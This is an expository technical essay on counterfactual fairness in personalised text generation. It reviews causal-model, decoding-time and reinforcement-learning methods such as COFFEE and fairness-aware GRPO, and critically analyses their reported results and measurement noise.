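One can also train a generator without requiring the remainder to be independent of the attribute. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) assume that a hidden factor $z$ influences both the attribute $a$ and the text $x$. In their main data set, 90% of restaurant reviews are positive and 90% of reviews of other businesses are negative. A model trained on these data may fail to separate positive sentiment from food as a topic.

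They rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment by the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction, with $z$ as the background. The network is a variational autoencoder, and its ordinary loss has a familiar weakness. The code $z$ can store the sentiment of the original text, so the decoder can ignore $a$. Hu and Li add three goals to the training:

- A classifier should recognise the new attribute in the rewritten text.
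- Encoding the rewritten text should give the original $z$ again.
- If the type of business is known, one should still be able to predict it from the rewritten text's $z$.

COFFEE's discriminator penalizes a remainder that predicts the attribute. Hu and Li's ordinary loss can even reward such prediction, because $z$ is supposed to be a cause of the attribute. They instead require $z$ to stay the same when the attribute changes. This requirement suits correlated data better, but the result depends on whether $z$ captures the hidden factor.

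The training data gave the type of business for fewer than 2% of reviews. The model gave 77.0% of its rewritten reviews the intended sentiment, while two earlier methods reached only 44.1% and 35.3% because they left many reviews unchanged. In 61.4% of the model's rewrites, a classifier found the type of business that usually goes with the new sentiment, where 50% would mean no link. Without the two training goals that protect $z$, the figure was 67.8%, so the causal training weakened the unwanted link but didn't remove it.

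Hu and Li didn't test rewriting with gender. They used gender only to generate new biographies, which requires an intervention but no counterfactual about an existing text. An ordinary model samples from

$$p(x \mid a) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z \mid a)$$

and therefore gives women the occupations that women have in the training data. Their model samples from

$$p(x \mid do(a)) = \sum_z p(x \mid a, z)\, p(z)$$

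where $do(a)$ means that one sets the attribute from outside, so that gender no longer affects which $z$ is likely. In the training data, gender matched one of two groups of occupations in 95% of biographies. The match was 84.7% in the ordinary model's texts and 62.4% in theirs. Perplexity rose from 17.0 to 32.0, so the new texts were less fluent.

### Letting the user keep some pathways

A fair generator may not need to remove every effect of gender. For example, a woman whose upbringing gave her a taste for musicals may still want texts with more about the songs. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user choose which causal pathways to remove.

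In their example, an analyst wants invented stories about job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age, and the model makes up their education, employment and salary. The analyst accepts salary differences that result from education but wants to remove all others. The analyst therefore permits the pathways sex → education → salary and sex → education → employment → salary. The method should remove sex → salary and sex → employment → salary.

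The method works outside the language model:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request, such as sex, age and salary.
2. A statistical model estimates from survey data how these variables are distributed together.
3. The system takes a causal diagram from a collection or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user selects effects to remove, and the system adjusts the population data accordingly.
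5. The system draws a complete set of facts from the adjusted population and tells the language model to write a story that contains them.

To remove all effects of sex, the fourth step recalculates each fact in causal order as if everyone had the same sex $x_0$:

$$Y_i' = f_i(x_0, Z, Y_1', \dots, Y_{i-1}', U_i)$$

Here $Z$ is the background, such as age, and $U_i$ is the individual's unobserved background for that fact. The method calculates employment from the adjusted education, then salary from both. In practice it assumes that each person keeps their rank among comparable people, which again no data can confirm.

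Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models on three US surveys and an artificial population. Removing all effects reduced the average gap between groups from 8.65 to 0.64 percentage points for intermediate facts, such as income or employer type, and from 6.56 to 0.54 points for final ones, such as salary or diabetes. When they allowed effects through education in the artificial population, the salary gap fell from 9.27 to 4.15 points.

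It is less clear that the method can precisely separate permitted from forbidden pathways. When the researchers removed only mediated effects and made the exception for education, the mediated effect on salary rose from 6.96 to 7.26 points. It should have fallen, because it included the forbidden pathway through employment alone. The experiment didn't measure the two pathways separately.

These results also concern only the facts in a story. A story could give a woman the same salary as a man and still describe her less respectfully. The method also requires good population data and a credible causal diagram, which are usually unavailable for a film recommender.

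User-supplied facts raise the same problem as a fixed remainder. If an analyst enters a real woman's education, that value may already reflect how her sex affected her schooling, so generating a fair salary from it would mix a real history with a counterfactual one. Okanović and colleagues propose replacing the supplied education with its adjusted value. The equivalent for a film recommender would be to alter a woman's record of past reviews before generating her text.

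### Chance in the choice of words

Two texts can differ even if nothing about the person changes, because a generator usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities. Suppose a fair generator mentions either four or six features, with equal odds, for everybody. Two independent texts for the same woman will differ by two features half the time, so the average absolute difference between pairs of texts is 1, although the true gap is 0.

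Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing average scores over many texts. To find out what would have happened to one particular text, however, one has to hold chance fixed as well. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by writing the choice of each word as

$$\text{next word} = \arg\max_v\, (\lambda_v + g_v)$$

where $\lambda_v$ is the model's score for word $v$ and $g_v$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This gives every word exactly its usual probability, but now the random part is separate from the model.

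Suppose the model gives "gripping" a score of 1 and "slow" a score of 0, and the random numbers added to these scores are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the model writes "gripping". If changing the attribute lowers the score of "gripping" to 0.5, the totals become 0.7 and 0.9, and the model writes "slow" instead. The random numbers are the same in both cases, so the different word is due to the attribute.

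The original random numbers behind an existing text are often unknown. We can infer only that each observed word had the highest total, so Ravfogel and colleagues sample random numbers that are consistent with the text. The counterfactual therefore remains uncertain even if we know the whole model.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object that sharing random numbers between the original and the counterfactual preserves the randomness in choosing individual words, but not the meaning of the text. In one of their examples, a player in a text adventure sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the player sees a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. The shared random numbers make the player more likely to pick option 2 again, although a cautious player would probably hide.

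One method labels the meaning of the original text, infers which meaning would result after the change, and then favours texts with that meaning. A test on 250 biographies generated by GPT-2-XL used MiMiC to steer the model from male to female. With shared random numbers, the most likely profession changed in 40% of cases. With the new method, using profession as the meaning to preserve, the most likely profession changed in only 4%. Both methods produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so the new method didn't preserve professions by undoing the steering.

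The figure is low partly because the method deliberately favours texts that keep the original profession. This preference can also hide bias. If the model tends to turn surgeons into nurses when it writes about women, a fairness test should detect this, but holding the profession fixed would suppress it. Deciding what counts as the same meaning therefore also means deciding which mediated effects to ignore.

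Neither method is necessary for comparing average feature coverage, because sharing the random numbers doesn't change the average score of either version. Its only possible benefit is a more precise comparison, if the same draws raise or lower both scores together.

### Whether sex or race can change alone

All these methods treat the attribute as something that can change while some other part of the person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that race and sex aren't attributes of this kind.

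One worry is that other people's expectations of a woman, the way they treat her and the activities open to her are part of what it means to be a woman in a particular society, rather than separate consequences of her sex. It is then unclear what has changed if one changes only "sex" and keeps all of these, and in what sense the result is still the same person if one changes them too. The division into direct and mediated effects also becomes doubtful, because it requires a line between a person's sex and its consequences.

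Defenders of the swap can reply that it tests the model and not the person. COFFEE's attribute vector is a list of numbers, and replacing it with another list is a well-defined operation. If the generator mentions fewer features whenever it receives $r_{female}$, that is a fact about the generator, whichever account of sex is correct.

The reply works, but it limits what one can conclude. Kusner and colleagues define fairness by what would have happened to the person, and a test of the model alone doesn't establish that. Such a test also can't settle whether to attribute a woman's habit of writing short reviews to her as an individual or to her gender. A generator could ignore $r_{female}$ completely and still give women less informative texts because of that habit. Inspecting the vectors can't determine whether this is unfair, because that depends on which influences of gender one is willing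 to accept.

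## Training the generator to treat both versions of a person alike

After COFFEE's first stage, the generator can write text for the same woman using either $r_{female}$ or $r_{male}$, and the two texts may differ in quality. In the second stage, Wang and colleagues freeze the vectors of all users, items and attributes and train the rest of the generator to remove this difference. If the attribute vectors could change, training could make $r_{male}$ and $r_{female}$ identical. Swapping them would then produce no difference in quality, even if the remainders still carried gender information.

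### From a gap to a reward

Let $\mu$ be the average Q of the texts that the generator would write with the user's real attribute vector, and $\mu'$ the average with the other one. The training objective is now

$$\min \; \mathcal{L}_{gen} + \lambda\,|\mu - \mu'|$$

The first term keeps the generator close to the reviews people wrote. The second term penalises the gap in average quality, and $\lambda$ sets its weight (0.2 for the transformer on all three data sets). The discriminator is no longer used, because the remainders no longer change.

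One can estimate the gap for one user and one item by sampling $N$ texts with the real attribute vector and $N$ with the other one, scoring them all, and subtracting one average from the other. Reducing the gap is harder because neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which requires knowing how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. A tiny change affects the probabilities of words but not the texts already sampled. Q provides no gradient either, because Wang and colleagues treat it as a black box that returns a score, which could be a program that counts features or a panel of human raters.

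Reinforcement learning offers a way around both problems. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a generator with parameters $\theta$ writes the text $y$, then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[Q(Y)] = \sum_y Q(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y)\right]$$

The right-hand side requires only the scores of sampled texts and the gradients of their log-probabilities, which are easy to compute. Each sampled text gets a reward, and training makes texts with positive rewards more likely and texts with negative rewards less likely.

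Suppose that the texts with the real attribute have the higher average. The rewards are then

$$-(1-\eta)\,\frac{Q(y)}{N} \;\text{ for a real text,} \qquad \eta\,\frac{Q(y)}{N} \;\text{ for a swapped text}$$

where $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1. If the swapped texts have the higher average, the two formulas trade places. Finally, one subtracts each version's average reward from the rewards of its texts. Here is one update with $N = 3$ and $\eta = 0.6$:

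| Version | Features | Reward | Centred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 7 | −0.93 | 0 |
| Real | 6 | −0.80 | +0.13 |
| Real | 8 | −1.07 | −0.13 |
| Swapped | 5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Swapped | 4 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Swapped | 6 | 1.20 | +0.20 |

The averages are 7 and 5. The text with six features becomes more likely in both versions, while the text with eight becomes less likely in the better version and the text with four becomes less likely in the worse one. Without the centring, all three real texts would have negative rewards, including the one that brings the versions closer together.

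The weight $\eta$ determines how the gap closes. Training only raises the quality of the worse version when $\eta = 1$ and only lowers that of the better one when $\eta = 0$, which would achieve fairness by giving some people less information. For values in between, a change to the generator that adds one feature to both versions improves the fairness term by $\eta - (1 - \eta) = 2\eta - 1$, which is 0.2 for $\eta = 0.6$ and zero for $\eta = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues used 0.6 for the transformer on the two Amazon data sets and 0.5 in all other cases. With 0.5, only the generation loss stops the quality of both versions from falling together. This loss applies only to texts with the real attribute, since the data contain no reviews that a user wrote as a person of another gender.

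The rewards depend on which version has the higher average, but not on the size of the gap. If the averages were 7 and 6.9 instead of 7 and 5, with the same spread around them, the centred rewards would be the same. This makes the method sensitive to chance when $N$ is small. For example, suppose a fair generator mentions either four or six features, with equal odds, whichever attribute vector it receives. With three texts per version, the two sample averages differ 69% of the time, and each time the generator gets an update it doesn't need. These updates go in both directions and partly cancel out. Wang and colleagues also limited this stage to one pass over the data and used a tenth of the earlier learning rate.

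### Equal averages with unequal spreads

Suppose a woman's three texts mention five features each, while the three for the same person as a man mention one, five and nine. Both averages are five, so the penalty is zero, even though the male version sometimes gets a text with only one feature. Wang and colleagues leave other properties of the distribution, such as its variance, to future work.

Huang and colleagues had already used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which detects such differences. For two lists of equal length, it is the average absolute difference between scores in the same position after both lists are sorted. In the example, this gives $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 \approx 2.7$. Huang and colleagues scored the sentiment of their texts about bakers and accountants on a scale from 0 to 1 and found a distance of 0.13.

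They used the distance only to test their models, because training on it would have required sampling many continuations of every prompt, which would have taken too much computation. They instead trained with the model's hidden states, which have gradients, unlike sampled text, and made a sentiment classifier's outputs more similar when one country, occupation or name replaced another.

Human ratings suggest that this worked. For 50 continuations each of "You are a designer, and you" and "You are an accountant, and you", the distance fell from 0.333 to 0.056. For "Libya is" and "Iceland is", it fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These are only two pairs of prompts. The texts also became less relevant. The share of the news model's continuations that mentioned the occupation in the prompt fell from 9.9% before the fairness training to 6.4% with the weakest penalty on sentiment and 2.4% with the strongest.

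### Comparing prompts while the model writes

Like Huang and colleagues' method, some newer ones change a word in the prompt, but they do so during generation and leave the model's parameters alone. Banerjee, Java and colleagues (2023), in *All Should Be Equal in the Eyes of Language Models*, run the model on the real prompt and on a swapped one before each new word. Let $p$ be a word's probability after the real prompt and $p'$ its probability after the swapped one. With the settings that worked best for GPT-2 Large, the method multiplies $p$ by

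$$1 + \tanh\left(1000\,(p' - p)\right)$$

and then mixes in 1% of the original probability.

This can overshoot. Suppose "nurse" has a probability of 0.06 after "The woman works as a" and 0.02 after "The man works as a". The multiplier is almost 0 for the woman and almost 2 for the man, so the probability of "nurse" becomes about 0.0006 for her and 0.04 for him. This reverses the stereotype instead of removing it. Words whose probabilities differ by much less than a thousandth hardly change. In a test where 50% would mean no preference for stereotypes, the method lowered the language model Pythia's score from 65.0% to 56.7%. The share of cases in which Pythia ranked a sensible word above an unrelated one also fell, from 93.0% to 84.7%.

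Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, compare the real prompt with one in which a neutral marker replaces the sensitive words. They blend the two sets of word scores:

$$\hat{z} = (1 - \lambda)\, z_{real} + \lambda\, z_{masked}$$

The masked prompt is the same for a man and a woman. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the blend therefore shrinks any difference between their word scores to 40% of its size if the texts so far are identical. A second step keeps only words that are probable enough under both the blended scores and the masked prompt. With Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased decisions on a question-answering test fell from 0.27 to 0.14. Accuracy on school mathematics stayed about the same (47.5% against 47.9%), and generation was about 10% slower.

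Neither method scores the finished text, so neither can distinguish a harmless difference in content from a difference in quality. If a prompt asks for a film recommendation for a woman, both methods would push the recommendation towards the one a man or a person of unspecified gender would get, even if both films were equally good.

### Why reinforcement learning can widen the gap

Developers already use reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful. Demir and colleagues found in October 2026 that this can make the chatbots less fair. They began with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and first trained it on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. The result treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method that works as follows:

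1. Sample a group of answers to one prompt, here 16.
2. Score each answer with a reward model.
3. Subtract the group's average score and divide by its standard deviation.
4. Make answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a word for race (black or white) or gender, and the right answer didn't depend on that word. After 1,000 steps the model was more helpful, but the differences between groups had grown.

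To find the cause, Demir and colleagues had the reward model score the same answer after each prompt of a pair, using only answers with no words for race or gender. The answer scored higher after the "white" prompt in 69% of cases and after the "male" prompt in 74%, by about 0.24 points on average. This constant difference has no effect on GRPO, because step 3 subtracts it.

But the size of the advantage depended on which prompt the model had written the answer for. Answers written for white users scored 0.331 points higher after the white prompt, while answers written for black users scored only 0.153 points higher. On average, an answer written for the group in the prompt therefore scores about 0.09 points more than one written for the other group. For gender, the bonus is about 0.15. Step 3 doesn't remove these bonuses, because they differ between answers to the same prompt. GRPO therefore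 gradually trains the model to write differently for each group.

### Four ways to connect the two prompts

Ordinary GRPO never compares the answers to the two prompts, $x$ and $x'$. Demir and colleagues tried four ways of adding this comparison to training.

Response Matching takes an answer to either prompt and, at each position, penalises any difference between the model's next-word probabilities under $x$ and $x'$, including harmless ones such as a change of pronoun.

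Reward Symmetrization averages two scores for each answer $y$ to the prompt $x$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[ r(x, y) + r(x', \tau(y)) \right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\tau$ is a set of rules that swaps words such as "she" and "he" but leaves phrases like "Black Friday" alone. An answer that scores well only for its own group loses some of its advantage. But the method doesn't penalise the difference between the two scores, so an answer that scores 10 and 2, an average of 6, beats one that scores 5 under both prompts.

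Reward Expectation Matching is the closest to COFFEE. It penalises half the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers, $\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \mu')^2$. An answer $i$ to $x$ gets its usual GRPO reward plus the correction

$$-\alpha\,(\bar{r}_{-i} - \bar{r}')(r_i - \bar{r}_{-i})$$

where $r_i$ is its score, $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average of the other answers to $x$, $\bar{r}'$ is the average of the answers to $x'$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. For answers to $x'$ the correction works the other way round.

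With the six scores from the COFFEE example, the real texts with scores of 7, 6 and 8 would get corrections of 0, +0.38 and −0.23. The swapped texts with scores of 5, 4 and 6 would get 0, −0.23 and +0.38. The signs match COFFEE's, but these corrections are proportional to the estimated gap, so they tend to shrink as the gap closes. There is no counterpart to $\eta$ because the usual GRPO reward already pushes the scores of both versions upwards.

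The correction leaves an answer's own score, $r_i$, out of the estimated gap because an unusually high score would otherwise make that answer's version look better and so increase the penalty on the answer. COFFEE's rewards have this flaw, because each text's score helps to decide which version is ahead.

Both methods compare scores across the two versions, which is valid only if both are scored on the same scale. Feature coverage is a count, so a score of six means the same thing for any reader. A reward model's scores have no such common scale. The model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred, and its training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change the loss.

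Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt at a time. It uses $\tau$ to rewrite the answers written for men so that they refer to women, and scores them under the female prompt alongside the answers written for women. It does the reverse under the male prompt and penalises the gap in scores under each prompt.

Two invented cases show the difference. In the first, the answers to both prompts are equally good, but the reward model adds two points to every answer to the male prompt. In the second, the reward model adds no points, but the generator writes answers for each group that suit how the reward model scores that group.

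| | Equal answers, shifted scale | Answers tailored to each group |
|---|---|---|
| Women's answers, female prompt | 5 | 6 |
| Men's answers rewritten, female prompt | 5 | 5 |
| Men's answers, male prompt | 7 | 6 |
| Women's answers rewritten, male prompt | 7 | 5 |
| Gap without rewriting | 2 | 0 |
| Gaps with rewriting | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The untransformed method raises a false alarm in the first case and misses the problem in the second. The second case matters more here because ordinary GRPO encourages tailoring.

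### What the four methods achieved

Demir and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs at a time for testing. Three language models graded the answers on four points: whether the advice would be the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same abilities, whether the tone was neutral, and whether it avoided needless remarks about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four. Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored highest overall, and all the methods were similar in general helpfulness.

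One prompt was a question about how to help a black grandmother find a Medicare plan. The model trained with ordinary GRPO generated advice about special programmes for black patients and a suggestion to search for a "Black Medicare navigator". The model trained with the transformed method generated general Medicare advice, much like the advice for a white grandmother.

Each of the other methods failed in its own way. For example, a model trained with Reward Symmetrization told a woman who asked about mortgages that fixed rates were safer for women because of their lower incomes and career breaks, but it gave a man a neutral comparison. Demir and colleagues suspect that such remarks score well under both prompts, so averaging the two scores doesn't discourage them.

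Response Matching did well on tests with fixed answers but much worse on free text. In one pair about saving money, the white user received a statement that race had no bearing on the matter, while the black user received a referral to Black-led institutions. Yet the average divergence between the next-word probabilities was 0.005. An average can be this low if the two versions agree almost everywhere but diverge strongly at one word in a hundred, and that word can be enough to start a different paragraph.

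The grades give only a rough ranking. Each judge saw one answer of a pair and had to imagine how it would have looked for the other group, and agreement between the judges, corrected for chance, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. However, the results on DiscrimEval are consistent with the grades. In this test, the model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, about people who differ in race or gender, and ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, every trained model scored better than the starting model, so a developer who relied on BBQ alone would have missed the damage.

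All four methods slowed the growth of the gaps, but none kept them as small as in the starting model. After ordinary training with Reward Expectation Matching, for example, the DiscrimEval gap was still far larger than at the start. Even with the transformed method, answers written for a group scored 0.41 to 0.97 points higher under that group's prompt than rewritten answers from the other group. Before training, the two had scored almost the same. Strengthening the penalty by doubling $\alpha$ to 0.2 reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but also lowered helpfulness and the judges' scores.

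In a further experiment, Demir and colleagues added prompts where race or gender matters, such as some medical questions, and applied the fairness methods only where the attribute was irrelevant. The judges' scores for the prompts where it mattered fell under ordinary GRPO but held up under Reward Symmetrization and the transformed method. This is good evidence that models can be trained to treat groups equally only where the attribute is irrelevant. But the DiscrimEval gap now grew just as much with the fairness methods as without them. Models trained with the transformed method also got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer required treating groups differently. The benefit for free text therefore seems more robust than the benefit for decisions.

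### Closing one gap and opening another

All these methods close the gap in one score. *Pareto-Guided Teacher Alignment for Fair Personalized Text Generation* (Islam, 2026) examined what happens to other scores. The study used 440 prompts for messages about climate change or vaccination, each addressed to a reader of a stated gender, age group and region. Five audits compared the messages for readers who differed only in gender or only in age, covering persuasive pressure, formality, emotion, word associations and how well the message fitted its reader.

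A language model revised the messages to reduce the differences, and the generator, Qwen2.5-7B, then trained on the revisions. The table shows the gender gaps for the original generator and three of the nine variants. For the first variant, Qwen2.5-7B itself revised both messages of a pair together. For the second, a larger model revised both together, taking several audits into account. For the third, a selection procedure picked pairs of better and worse messages from the original and revised ones, and the generator trained on those pairs.

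| Gender gap (lower is better) | Original | Self-revision | Larger model | Better and worse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: persuasion | 0.833 | 0.791 | 0.877 | 0.759 |
| Climate: formality | 0.071 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Climate: word associations | 0.900 | 0.594 | 1.064 | 0.398 |
| Vaccination: persuasion | 0.844 | 0.764 | 0.747 | 0.927 |
| Vaccination: formality | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
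| Vaccination: word associations | 0.385 | 0.261 | 0.452 | 0.481 |

Training on pairs of better and worse messages reduced all three gaps for climate messages and increased all three for vaccination. Revision by the larger model increased the persuasion gap for climate messages and reduced it for vaccination. These increases occurred even though the selection procedure accepted a message only if it improved the persuasion gap without making other measures much worse. The procedure filtered only the training examples, not the new messages that the trained generator writes.

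Islam concludes that no method is best on every measure, which is true of these results. But a developer might settle for a method that does little harm, and self-revision comes close to that. With Qwen, it reduced every gap for climate messages and made them only very slightly less suited to their readers. For vaccination messages, only the formality gap between men and women got worse. The result didn't fully hold for another generator, Gemma 2 9B, where self-revision increased the persuasion gaps for vaccination.

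Small differences in the table mean little because the generator wrote only one message per prompt, so part of every gap is chance, and the study reports no margins of error. The reversals between the two topics might also be partly chance.

COFFEE can combine several measures by adding them in Q, and Wang and colleagues tried the sum of feature coverage and text length. But two texts can have the same sum and still differ on each measure. For example, a text with four features and 30 words has the same total as one with six features and 28 words. To make sure that each gap closes, one would need a separate penalty, with its own weight, for each measure.

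### When a prompt edit is enough

On the same six scores, COFFEE's rewards and Reward Expectation Matching push the generator in the same directions. The attribute vector therefore doesn't close the gap. It is used earlier, to supply the second version of the person when the input contains no word to edit, as with the film generator.

If the attribute appears in the prompt as a word, editing the word is simpler and more reliable. It needs no first stage of training, no gender labels for users, and no learned remainder that might still contain the attribute. The edited prompt is also exactly what the model would receive from a user who had written the other word. The same applies to a chatbot that stores facts about its users as text, if those facts state the attribute explicitly.

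Editing becomes unreliable when the text only implies the attribute. Demir and colleagues' rules don't change names or implicit cues, and they swap every gendered word in an answer, including those about other people. Their training pairs state race or gender outright, so the results don't show whether the model would also treat users alike when it has to infer their group from dialect or a mention of Kwanzaa. A language model could rewrite such passages, but Demir and colleagues rejected this for their training because of the cost and because the rewriting might introduce new demographic differences.

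A separate attribute vector could in principle cover these cases, since it doesn't depend on any particular word. But it would have to capture how the model responds to all the cues together, and the cues would remain in the conversation, where the model could still use them. COFFEE avoids this difficulty only because its generator receives vectors derived from the user's words during training instead of the words themselves.

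## Measured effects in personalised recommendation text

Wang and colleagues tested COFFEE on three sets of reviews.

| | Users | Items | Reviews | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon video games | 9,511 | 5,173 | 59,374 | Reviewer's gender, guessed from the name |
| Amazon films and television | 28,001 | 12,888 | 265,646 | Reviewer's gender, guessed from the name |
| Yelp restaurants | 35,714 | 24,900 | 1,499,291 | Restaurant's price range |

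Yelp has four price ranges, but Wang and colleagues merged the top two because the most expensive restaurants were rare. Reviews mention an average of 3.15 features for cheap restaurants, 3.72 for mid-priced ones and 4.38 for expensive ones. The untreated transformer, PETER, reproduced this order, with averages of 3.26, 3.68 and 4.03. Wang and colleagues argue that a restaurant shouldn't get a worse explanation if only its prices change. This counterfactual is easier to understand than one about gender, since restaurants do change their prices.

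### Methods and measures

They compared COFFEE with these alternatives:

- RAW is the untreated generator.
- ADV erases the attribute from the whole user or restaurant vector with a discriminator, a method adapted from *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (2021).
- NORM deletes training reviews until the gap between the group averages is below a tenth of its original size. This took less than 2% of the Amazon reviews and less than 18% of Yelp's.
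- BT translates the training reviews into Chinese and back, which tends to flatten differences in style.
- ATTR is COFFEE's first stage alone, with a separate attribute vector but no fairness training.
- NATTR is the same model with the attribute vector switched off while it writes.

In a variant called COFFEE-NT, Q also includes the number of tokens in the text.

For each user $u$ and item $i$ in the test set $D$, let $\mu_{ui}$ be the average feature coverage with the real attribute and $\mu'_{ui}$ the average with another one. Wang and colleagues estimated each average from three sampled texts. The individual counterfactual gap is

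$$\text{Ind-CF} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D}\left|\mu_{ui}-\mu'_{ui}\right|$$

The group counterfactual gap averages the effect of a swap over a whole group before taking the absolute value. With $k$ groups, and $D_a$ for the test cases of group $a$, it is

$$\text{Grp-CF} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a}\sum_{a'\neq a}\left|\frac{1}{|D_a|}\sum_{(u,i)\in D_a}\left(\mu_{ui}-\mu'_{ui}\right)\right|$$

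where $\mu'_{ui}$ uses the attribute $a'$. Demographic disparity involves no swap. It is the average difference between the groups' real averages, $\bar\mu_a$ and $\bar\mu_b$, over all pairs of groups:

$$\text{DDP} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{a<b}\left|\bar\mu_a-\bar\mu_b\right|$$

For the untreated Yelp generator, the three differences are 0.42, 0.35 and 0.77, so the disparity is 0.51.

The next table gives the results for gender with PETER, averaged over three training runs. Lower values are fairer. The first three methods have no active attribute vector to swap, so only their disparity can be measured.

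| | Games: individual gap | Games: group gap | Games: disparity | Films: individual gap | Films: group gap | Films: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAW | – | – | 1.18 | – | – | 0.57 |
| ADV | – | – | 0.62 | – | – | 0.26 |
| NATTR | – | – | 0.63 | – | – | 0.27 |
| ATTR | 2.68 | 0.75 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| COFFEE | 1.26 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| COFFEE-NT | 1.15 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

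### Separation without fairness training

Separating the attribute made the generator's output less equal on two of the three data sets. Disparity rose from 1.18 to 1.40 for games and from 0.51 to 0.64 for Yelp, but fell from 0.57 to 0.37 for films. With NRT, the older recurrent generator, disparity again rose for games (from 1.42 to 1.65), but the other two results reversed, with a slight rise for films (0.46 to 0.48) and a fall for Yelp (0.56 to 0.50).

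There was little reason to expect the first stage to improve fairness, because it still trains the model to predict what people wrote, and a label for the group makes group differences easier to learn. The Yelp reviews have a disparity of 0.82. PETER's output had a disparity of 0.51, and adding a price token raised it towards the level in the reviews. A developer who stopped after the first stage could therefore end up with a less fair generator.

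The ATTR results also indicate roughly how much of the disparity passes through the attribute vector. For games, swapping the vector changes a group's average by 0.75 features, while the groups' real averages differ by 1.40. If the swap moves each group towards the other, a difference of about 0.65 remains. NATTR, which switches the vector off, gives a second estimate of this remainder, 0.63. For films, both estimates are 0.27. They agree less well for Yelp, at 0.20 and 0.32.

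So nearly half of the disparity for games, and almost three quarters of it for films, seems to enter the text in another way. The remainder may contain gender information, which is particularly plausible for films because that model was trained without the discriminator's term. The items may also contribute, since men and women review different films and some films may give a writer more to mention. Neither estimate separates these two explanations.

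### What the fairness training adds

The second stage reduced disparity to 0.68 for games, 0.07 for films and 0.13 for Yelp. For films, this was clearly better than the best alternative, BT, at 0.16. For games, ADV (0.62), NATTR (0.63) and BT (0.65) all did slightly better than plain COFFEE, and only COFFEE-NT did much better, at 0.08. Wang and colleagues write that COFFEE significantly outperforms the baselines on every fairness measure for games, but for disparity this is true only of COFFEE-NT.

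NORM isn't a dependable alternative. On Yelp it reached 0.09 just by deleting reviews, but for games it barely changed PETER's disparity (1.13) and raised NRT's from 1.42 to 1.79.

Counting tokens can help to equalise features because longer texts tend to mention more features. Length may also be easier to train on, since a count of five or six features is a coarse signal with only three texts per version, and early results for NRT support this. For games, rewarding equal length alone reduced the disparity in features to 0.03, while rewarding equal feature coverage reduced it only to 0.51. For films, the two rewards did about equally well (0.23 and 0.24).

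The film result with PETER is also odd because disparity fell by 0.30, although the penalty acts only on differences between a person's two versions, and those amounted to just 0.10 features at group level before the second stage. The vectors were frozen, so the generator must have changed how it uses the remainders or the items. Perhaps the training made feature coverage depend less on the user in general, but Wang and colleagues don't investigate this. The drop is at least evidence against the worst outcome that leakage could produce, where the generator compensates by relying more on gender information in the remainder, because that would have left disparity unchanged.

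### How much of the individual gap is chance

After fairness training, the group gap for films is 0.01 and the individual gap is 1.13. One reason the individual gap is larger is that effects in opposite directions cancel out when averaged over a group, but not in the individual gap.

The other reason is sampling. Wang and colleagues don't report how large the individual gap would be for a perfectly fair generator, but one can work it out roughly. Suppose that the feature counts of both versions have the same distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that one samples $N$ texts of each. The difference between the two sample averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$. If it is approximately normal, its average absolute value is

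$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi N}}$$

For $N = 3$ this is about $0.65\,\sigma$. A larger test set doesn't lower it, because the formula takes the absolute value for each user and item before averaging. In the group gap, chance differences are positive as often as negative, so they nearly cancel out over thousands of cases.

The paper doesn't give $\sigma$. If texts for the same user and film typically varied by 1.7 features, chance alone would explain an individual gap of 1.13, and the film generator could already be perfectly fair. If they varied by 1.5, chance would explain a gap of only 0.98. The measured gaps of 1.47 before training and 1.13 after it would then correspond to true gaps of about 1.3 and 0.7 for every user, so the real improvement would be larger than the 23% in the table. But the training may also have made the texts more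 uniform, which would reduce the gap due to chance, and so the measured gap, without making anyone's treatment fairer. I don't see a way to choose between these explanations without knowing $\sigma$.

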